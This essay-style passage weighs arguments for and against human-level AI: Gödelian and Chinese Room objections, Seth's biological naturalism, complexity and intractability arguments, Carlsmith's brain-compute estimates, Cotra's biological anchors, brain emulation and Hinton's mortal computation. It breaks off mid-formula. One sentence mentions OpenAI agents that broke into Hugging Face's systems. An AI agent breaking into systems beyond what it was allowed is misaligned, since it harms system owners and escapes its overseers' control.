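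An immaterial soul that was certain of its own consistency would run into the same contradiction, so the contradiction can't show that people aren't computers. Later logicians have also struggled to repair the argument. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of it. In 1951, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, proved this either/or statement in a formal system for truth and provability.

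Even if Lucas were right, that would show little about what AI can do. He wrote that machines may outdo minds in nearly all respects, and he admitted that the question they fail on is "niggling" and even "trivial". He wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, and one difference is enough to settle that. He also allowed that people might build a system of valves and relays so complicated that it had a mind. He would not have called it a machine, because nobody could work out its behavior from its parts, but Bengio's argument would still apply to it.

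Penrose's version would matter more if it worked, because he thinks human mathematical insight depends on physics no computer can simulate. By late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, although his view might lead one to expect AI to do badly at original mathematics. These proofs don't refute Penrose, whose argument concerns what an idealised mathematician could know in principle, but any limit of the kind he describes must lie beyond much of the mathematics people actually do.

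### Understanding and consciousness

Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980 against the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He imagined a person in a room who matches Chinese characters by their shape, using a rulebook. According to Searle, a computer running a program does no more than this and has no access to what its symbols mean.

Many critics give the systems reply, which is that the person is only one component, and the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply don't accept this, because the program running in the person's head might understand things that the person does not. The dispute is over whether understanding has to be something the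 person would notice, and better chatbots won't settle it.

Searle grants the machine human-level performance, at least in written conversation, because his Chinese Room thought experiment would fail if the room's answers were poor. He also accepts the physical reading of the premise. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as saying that "our bodies with our brains are" machines. Searle objects that a program alone lacks the causal powers by which brains produce minds.

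The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He thinks conscious artefacts may have to be much more like living things than today's computers are, but he doesn't claim that they are impossible or that he has proved his view.

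He argues in part that brains lack the clean division between software and hardware found in computers. Neurons signal to one another partly with nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling is tied to keeping the cell alive.

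Seth uses these details against a popular argument for conscious machines. In the argument, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that consciousness would fade while behaviour stays the same, so silicon brains can presumably be conscious. Seth replies that real silicon parts would not respond exactly as neurons do. If behaviour changes along the way, there is less reason to think that consciousness survives.

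The other part of Seth's case starts from the theory that perception is prediction. The brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. Many of these guesses are about the body's own condition and help keep it within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. Even single cells keep themselves alive, by constantly rebuilding the material they are made of. Computers do nothing like this, so they may lack what consciousness depends on.

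In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, the philosopher Johannes Kleiner doubts that the argument singles out life, noting that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Others criticize Seth's comparison of a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. One contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Seth could agree, because he accepts that simulating a computation is enough to carry it out, but he questions whether consciousness is a computation.

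Seth, by contrast, defines intelligence by what a system can do, borrowing the definition "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On that definition, a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be intelligence, even if it works nothing like a brain. A chess program, for example, wins real games. So Seth's view, like Searle's, is compatible with machines that match people at every task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 are a small-scale example, because the break-in was real whether or not they understood what they were doing.

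Two qualifications could still connect consciousness to capability. Seth says that consciousness might in practice be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. He also says that some abilities might depend on biological processes that no computer could simulate well enough. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar claim, that familiar kinds of computer can't achieve some crucial type or degree of function or behaviour, as one of two versions of biological naturalism. He finds neither version entirely compelling. To show that this limits AI, someone would have to name the ability and explain why no approximation would be good enough. Conversation and chess were once natural candidates, but Seth now uses both as examples of what machines can do without a humanlike mind.

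### Complex brains and imperfect models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a direct claim about capability. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that human-level AI is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's and himself an AI researcher, reviewed the book in detail. In outline, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain.
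2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Predictive mathematical models of complex systems are impossible.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and modelling it by averaging over space and time loses information. Fluid turbulence is one of the simplest examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model is bound to fail, because its results will diverge exponentially from the real system's behaviour.

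Rapaport replies that premise 4 may mean either that no mathematics *now known* can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable. They review existing methods, find them inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no revolution in mathematics will supply better ones. The textbook on complex systems that they cite takes the opposite view, that such systems are "algorithmic".

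Premises 1 and 2 are weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, or reproducing its inner workings step by step, from simulating it, or getting the same results by any method. Most AI researchers want only the results. Even someone trying to emulate a brain would not need to predict it perfectly. There is no generic human brain, so a perfect emulation would have to copy one particular person, whereas human-level AI only has to fall within the range of human ability.

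Exponential divergence is less of a problem than it sounds, for a similar reason. Small errors grow so fast in weather models that nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. The models still produce realistic weather, with storms and dry spells at about the right frequency. Likewise, a simulated brain might diverge from the original person's within seconds and still think like a human being.

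Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the world itself is so complex that nobody can supply the models a machine would need to act in it. They write that people need self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't offer this either, and that we should ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. All thinking leaves out some detail. A balloonist, for example, doesn't track the atoms of gas in the balloon, and would fly it worse by trying. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that a machine might miss a pun or fail to respond properly to a cry for help. Rapaport points out that people do too, and that an AI that misses puns "might still 'rule the world'".

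Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about language is the easiest to check. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a neural network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and developers built them by training on text, without first finding a mathematical theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that chatbots sometimes respond badly, but that again demands perfection. Rapaport's forecast also looks wrong now. In 2023 he thought that language models only looked as if they could reason and make plans, and that the missing abilities would have to come from combining them with older, rule-based AI. By 2026 developers were training models to plan and carry out long tasks with software tools. Searle would ask whether the models truly understand their plans, but the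 answer doesn't change how many of the tasks they finish.

If Landgrebe and Smith were right about emulation, that would mainly undermine Chalmers's route to AI, which depends on simulating a brain closely. Bengio's route would still be possible, because it requires a system that learns to do what brains do and doesn't require a model of any brain.

### Whether human behaviour can be learned from data

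In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to rule out learning too, this time with a mathematical proof. They don't object to the idea that human cognition is a form of computation, and they consider it a useful tool for cognitive science. But they claim that producing human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that they soon exceed anything people could obtain. They conclude that existing AI systems are at best decoys, which can't really have human-like cognition.

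They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution *D* of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is what a person did in it. The task is to find a program *A*, with a description no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves suitably a little more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia needs only a method with a non-negligible chance of finding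 such a program.

With a target this low, a proof that Ingenia must fail would be a striking result. Van Rooij and colleagues argue by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another that computer scientists already know to be hard. The hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, concerns strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is told that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which is true. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, anyone could easily solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running the method on the labelled strings and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is hard, no such method exists.

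Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error in *D*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction depends on this, because the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. But a method could learn human behaviour well and still be useless on arbitrary strings. The proof establishes that no efficient method learns every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned.

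Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would imply that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, yet AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, a trivial task.

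Learnable problems differ from unlearnable ones in their structure. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that image-recognition networks are designed to exploit. Inductive biases that suit such regularities can make it easy to solve a problem that would be hopeless for a blind search. The unlearnable cases tend to look quite different, as with data from a cryptographic function, which its designers built so that nobody could work backwards from the output.

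A defender might answer that people can carry out cryptographic procedures too, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that people need pencil and paper for anything so elaborate. If the data include their written working, the learning problem may become much easier, and if not, the problem is unnatural. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so failing to do so wouldn't make an AI less intelligent than a human.

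Van Rooij and colleagues also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia such favourable conditions. Guerzhoy objects that they also made the task harder, by requiring a method that works on every distribution, so the result doesn't bound the difficulty of the real task. He doesn't claim that human-like behaviour *is* tractable to learn. Nobody has proved that either, and it would be difficult to prove it either way without a mathematical description of what counts as human-like.

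Pretraining a language model is close to Ingenia's task. The situation is a stretch of text, the behaviour is the word that a person wrote next, and the models do far better than random guessing. Their success can't refute a theorem about intractability, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations get larger without limit. But for the same reason, even if the faulty proof were repaired, the theorem could not show that learning is out of reach at the sizes people deal with. A repaired proof would still count against Bengio's Claim 1, which relies on improved pretraining, but not against Hypothesis 1 or emulation, where engineers get their program by scanning a brain rather than inferring it from behaviour.

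### Bodies and the brain-computer comparison

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most persistent early critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that researchers had mistaken intelligence for the application of rules to facts. A cook in a busy kitchen sees at once, without consulting a list, that the smoke matters and the colour of the walls doesn't, because the cook has a body, needs and years of practice. Programmers who try to write this knowledge down as rules need further rules about when each rule applies, and more rules for those, with no obvious place to stop.

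This was a good objection to the AI of the time, and it partly explains why that approach stalled. It doesn't carry over easily to deep learning, in which nobody writes the rules. Dreyfus later recognised that neural networks avoided this problem, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared people's needs and bodies. Language models have no bodies, yet they have learned from text alone a great deal of the everyday knowledge that he thought people could get only by living in the world. His argument is more persuasive for physical skills such as cooking, but even there it is about what an AI would need, and engineers can give a machine sensors and limbs. A rogue AI could also do much of its damage through computer networks, without a body.

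Later critics have focused on the comparison between brains and computers, which goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of highly simplified neurons could carry out logical operations. Seth calls the comparison "an increasingly inconvenient fiction". Many who agree with him describe the brain with the mathematics of continuous change, which physicists use to describe a planet's orbit, and treat thinking as something brain, body and surroundings do together. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists the differences that neuroscientists raise when AI researchers compare deep learning to the brain. Real neurons send brief spikes, while artificial ones pass on continuous values, and real synapses are vastly more complex. The standard training algorithm for deep networks is not biologically plausible. These networks may also have hundreds of layers, while the brain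 has only a few.

These differences between brains and current AI don't show that AI must perform worse. If anything, they support the achievable reading, since the networks learned to write, play chess and recognise images despite them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses as its standard whether machines can predict and steer the world, and a machine might do that whether it has three layers or hundreds.

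The differences matter more for anyone who wants to copy a brain. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the small-scale details average out. Conventional computers are designed so that a programmer can similarly ignore the voltages in the chip. Seth warns that evolution had no reason to build brains this way. Stray chemicals, electric fields and the exact timing of signals may affect what a brain does next. Researchers have recently developed measures of whether a coarse description of a system predicts its future as well as a detailed one. These could in principle show how much of this detail a simulation can leave out. If it can leave out very little, a computer could still simulate a brain, but the simulation would need far more precise measurements and far more computing power.

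## How much computing the brain does, and whether it can be copied

In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to simulate a human brain as a network of neural populations, and 10⁴³ FLOP/s to simulate the random behaviour of its individual molecules. Fugaku, one of the fastest supercomputers of 2020, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computers might therefore have been fast enough to simulate a brain years ago, or might never be, depending on how much detail the simulation needs.

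The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to narrow this range for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can, and asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, whatever method the computer used. He compares this to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If that one contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

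### From synapses to operations

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that brain cells send one another:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. They connect at synapses, of which there are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ in total.
2. An average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second.
3. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals therefore cross synapses every second.
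4. Each signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this with one addition, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
5. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires and how synapses change as the brain learns. With these included, Carlsmith finds a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith thinks this is too high because firing uses a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired even 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

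Step 4 is easier to dispute. A real synapse changes the neuron's voltage over several milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 operations per signal to capture the shape of that change. Some simulations also update every synapse each millisecond whether or not a signal arrives, which takes at least 10¹⁷ updates a second. Carlsmith leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells because it can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that cells send. That reason doesn't justify leaving out signals that bypass synapses, such as the nitric oxide that Seth emphasises. Carlsmith guesses that these signals matter but take relatively little computing to model, though he says this is not at all clear.

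He gives less weight to the functional method, which starts from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations a second, and he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. But the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain, and some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest that Moravec's estimate for the retina was too low.

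The limit method sets an upper bound using Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. Sandberg used this to calculate that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than this, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A last approach, which he did not vet, uses the speed at which information moves around the brain and gives between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

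Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance a computer would need more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they may have leaned towards low figures and that little of the evidence is conclusive.

In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, ten of these chips, costing about $100,000, had the raw speed of a brain. But nobody had the software to make them think like a brain, and they might also have lacked the memory, which Carlsmith's figures leave out.

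### A lifetime of learning

Training a machine-learning system takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times as many. It is therefore fairer to compare the computation used to train an AI with all the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

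| Assumed speed of the brain | Total over 30 years | Lifetimes in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | 1/10,000 |

The last column uses 10²⁶ because Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), recently disclosed a figure of that size in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as adding that many took "considerably less", and relays a clarification that the figure includes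 reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

So if the brain is at the top of Carlsmith's range, Anthropic built some of the best AI of 2026 with no more computation than a person's brain does during their upbringing. If the brain is nearer the middle, a model could have used up to a hundred times as much.

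Neither result shows that a machine with this much computing power will be intelligent. A data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations multiplying random numbers and learn nothing. Kaplan credits much of the progress to better algorithms, and some of his data show how much the later stages of training matter. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

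The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution's search for the inductive biases that a newborn's brain already has. AI developers have to find their own substitutes. But a language model learns from text that millions of people wrote, so it draws on far more than one lifetime of thought. These effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Biological anchors

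In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who drew on his estimates, tried to use comparisons like these to forecast when people would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" were guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system. The lowest was based on the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest on the computation done over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

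Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between these two. For these, she assumed that the AI would need roughly as much computing power to run as a brain, and estimated how much training a neural network of that size would require. The answer depends heavily on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might get it only after months. Cotra then projected when someone could afford each amount of training, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median date was around 2050.

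In 2022 she brought it forward to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that training with quick feedback might be sufficient to produce it. Little of the change came from new facts about brains. In late 2023 she gave a median of 13 years for a slightly different milestone, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

Her lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so even knowing the brain's speed exactly would have left the date very uncertain. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. The Claude figures suggest this was too little, at least for the abilities those models have. They don't settle what it would take to train an AI with all the abilities she had in mind.

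### Copying the brain instead

Emulation avoids the search for an algorithm, because the brain being copied supplies one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation much as Rapaport does. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would only simulate the writer. If you asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

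To copy an animal's brain in a computer model, researchers have to record its neurons firing while it is alive, map the brain's wiring from thin slices after it dies, and fit the model to the results. The wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect but not how each neuron responds to its inputs, so the researchers need the recordings as well.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Simulations so far |
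|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten animals | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Single regions |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. One recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some basic use of its senses. Simulation is difficult partly because a crawling worm twists so much that researchers lose track of its neurons under the microscope, and the best recordings cover only about half of them. The wiring diagram also doesn't fully show how signals travel. In 2023 Randi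 and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the diagram, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. This is good evidence for Seth's warning that a model can't safely leave such details out.

A model of the fruit fly's brain offers some evidence the other way. A group at the University of California, Berkeley built it in 2024 from the brain's complete wiring diagram, using very simple digital neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how the group fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing rates matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the activity behind a single act of feeding and of grooming. So for some behaviours,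 wiring and simple neurons can reproduce much of the relevant activity. But most of the virtual brain was kept silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model couldn't learn, fly or court a mate.

Modellers would most like to have activity and wiring data from the same animal. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish as it responded to a series of tasks, then scanned its brain, and expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. A larger project did something similar for a mouse, using a cubic millimetre of visual cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Its members have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand.

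That checking used to make mapping a whole mouse brain look hopeless. Software traces each neuron through millions of images but sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and correcting a single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with checking alone costing $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million might be enough. He expects savings from a Google tracing program that cuts the human work about eightyfold, from proteins that give each neuron its own colour, and from a technique that swells brain tissue until ordinary microscopes can resolve its synapses. These methods have worked on small samples, but nobody has yet used them to map a whole mouse brain.

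### What a human brain would require

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed, so it took around ten hours. It was a test of whether the hardware could run a simulation that large, and the result was far from a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual neurons, and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

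To do this with real wiring, someone would first have to map it. Images of a whole human brain would fill more than 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. The largest human sample so far has about 16,000 identified cells, including 104 neurons that researchers have fully checked.

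Recording the activity is harder, and money may not solve it. The best optical methods follow about a million neurons in a mouse, 20 times a second. Following every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce nearly a million times as much data, and researchers would have to get light or electrodes deep into a living person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then inferring the behaviour of human neurons from dead tissue. Nobody can do this yet, and emulating a human brain now depends on it.

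Computing power is less of an obstacle. Schons estimates that a human emulation with simple neurons would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 20,000 graphics chips. The 2025 report that he led gives a much lower figure for the mouse than he does, and scaling it up by the number of neurons gives about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human. Both human figures exceed the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, because an emulation has to do things the brain's way even where another way would take less computing. The chips would also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or one another. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the lack of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms", as the main barrier.

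Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years, though he warns that his error bars are wide. If that succeeds, he guesses that a mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s and a human one, costing tens of billions of dollars, in the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. His budget for it is also lower than his own extrapolation for the wiring diagram alone, so it is enough only if mapping gets much cheaper. In a fairly similar older forecast, Sandberg and Bostrom gave emulation about a 50% chance by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

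AI could speed this up, as the tracing program already has. Schons doubts it will shorten the whole schedule by much, because technicians still have to prepare, slice and scan tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can work.

### What emulation still adds

Even on Schons's optimistic schedule, an emulation of a human brain would arrive after the 5 to 20 years that Bengio and Hinton gave in 2023, so it can't be what makes their estimates plausible. When Chalmers wrote in 2010, emulation was the clearest reason to think that human-level AI was feasible at all, because no other method was obviously working. Developers have since trained models that write software and prove theorems without copying any brain, and their performance is now much better evidence about what engineers can build.

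Emulation still supports the argument because it faces different obstacles from deep learning, and might continue to progress if deep learning stalled well short of human-level AI. Someone who thinks current methods are a dead end, as LeCun does, would still have to explain why emulation would fail too. Emulation is also the most direct test of whether a brain is computable, which the success of language models doesn't settle. A simulated fly that learned, courted and navigated like a real one would show that a computer can capture what matters in at least one brain. Researchers could then remove details from the model to see which ones are necessary.

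People might one day emulate a brain on a computer and still not learn the principles of intelligence that Bengio hopes to find. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they still could not work out from the results how it processes information.

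Some people value emulation mainly for safety, because an emulated person would start out with human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulation would be a mostly aligned AGI, but warns that it could also be very powerful, able to modify its own mind, and cut off from the rest of humanity. The article opposes research towards emulation on the grounds that the research itself is harmful. Schons took up the subject hoping that brain data could make AI share human values, but is now less sure of this because AI is developing so fast.

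## Why Hinton thinks digital computers learn better than brains

For about 50 years, Geoffrey Hinton believed that making AI a little more like the brain would make it work a little better. He abandoned this belief in early 2023. He had been looking for ways to run neural networks on as little energy as the brain uses. When he compared such machines with ordinary digital computers, he came to think that the digital ones might already learn better than brains and were only smaller. TIME called this a "slow eureka moment", although Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told an interviewer he had "suddenly switched" his views. In October 2023, he said on a panel, transcribed in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, that digital AI is "probably just a better form of intelligence" and that it could not have evolved because it uses too much energy.

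Bengio's Hypothesis 1 rests on what brains and computers have in common. Hinton accepts it, and told the same panel that there is no reason to believe people can do anything that neural networks can't. But this only justifies expecting machines to be as good as people. Hinton's alarm comes from a difference between brains and computers, which is the subject of Hypothesis 2. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio recommended a lecture Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. He wrote that it explained why machines that used only the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman.

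In a November 2026 television interview, which appeared in Chinese as 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), Hinton still described neural networks as more like human brains than like ordinary software, because they learn from data, but also as alien.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. An ordinary computer has to carry out a program exactly, so its chips need very precise manufacturing and enough power to keep every 0 distinct from every 1. This lets anyone copy a program, or the weights of a neural network, to a different machine and get the same behaviour. Hinton calls the knowledge in such weights immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024).

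Engineers could save a great deal of energy by giving up this exactness and storing each weight as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily it lets current through). If a voltage represents a neuron's activity, the current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The circuit therefore does the multiplying and adding that make up most of a network's work. But cheap components vary in ways that nobody has measured. The network would learn weights that suit its own chip and would be useless on any other, so its knowledge would be lost if the chip broke. This is called mortal computation, and brains work in much the same way. Nobody has yet given it a positive definition, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* counts a computation as mortal if it is not immortal.

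Hinton spent his last few years at Google trying to build machines like this. He told Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker that each one "would have to go to school" but would use 30 watts instead of a megawatt. Scanlan republished Rothman's profile with annotations.

Mortal computers are hard to train. Developers train ordinary networks by backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an exact description of what every component did, which nobody has for a mortal computer. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids the backward pass. Each layer adjusts its own weights to become more active on real data and less active on fake data, without any information about the other layers. On several small test problems, the algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as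 well. By May 2023, Hinton was writing in the summary of his Cambridge lecture that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) also says that many brain-inspired methods suit analog chips but don't necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital ones.

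These results compare backpropagation with the analog methods people have invented so far, not with the brain's own method, which is still unknown. Hinton said in a February 2026 interview, transcribed by Singju Post (2026), that we don't know how a brain gets the information it needs to decide whether to strengthen or weaken a connection. His case that digital computers learn better therefore has to rest on how much they learn and how easily they share it.

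### How copies pool what they learn

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once. The basic procedure is:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy receives a different batch of data.
3. Each copy uses backpropagation to work out how it should change every weight to do better on its own batch.
4. The copies send one another these proposed changes and average them, weight by weight.
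5. Every copy applies the average. The copies are now identical again, and each receives a new batch.

Suppose one of the weights is 0.50. One copy proposes raising it by 0.04, a second lowering it by 0.01 and a third raising it by 0.03. The average is a rise of 0.02, so all three copies change the weight to 0.52. With N copies, the rule for each weight *w* is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N,

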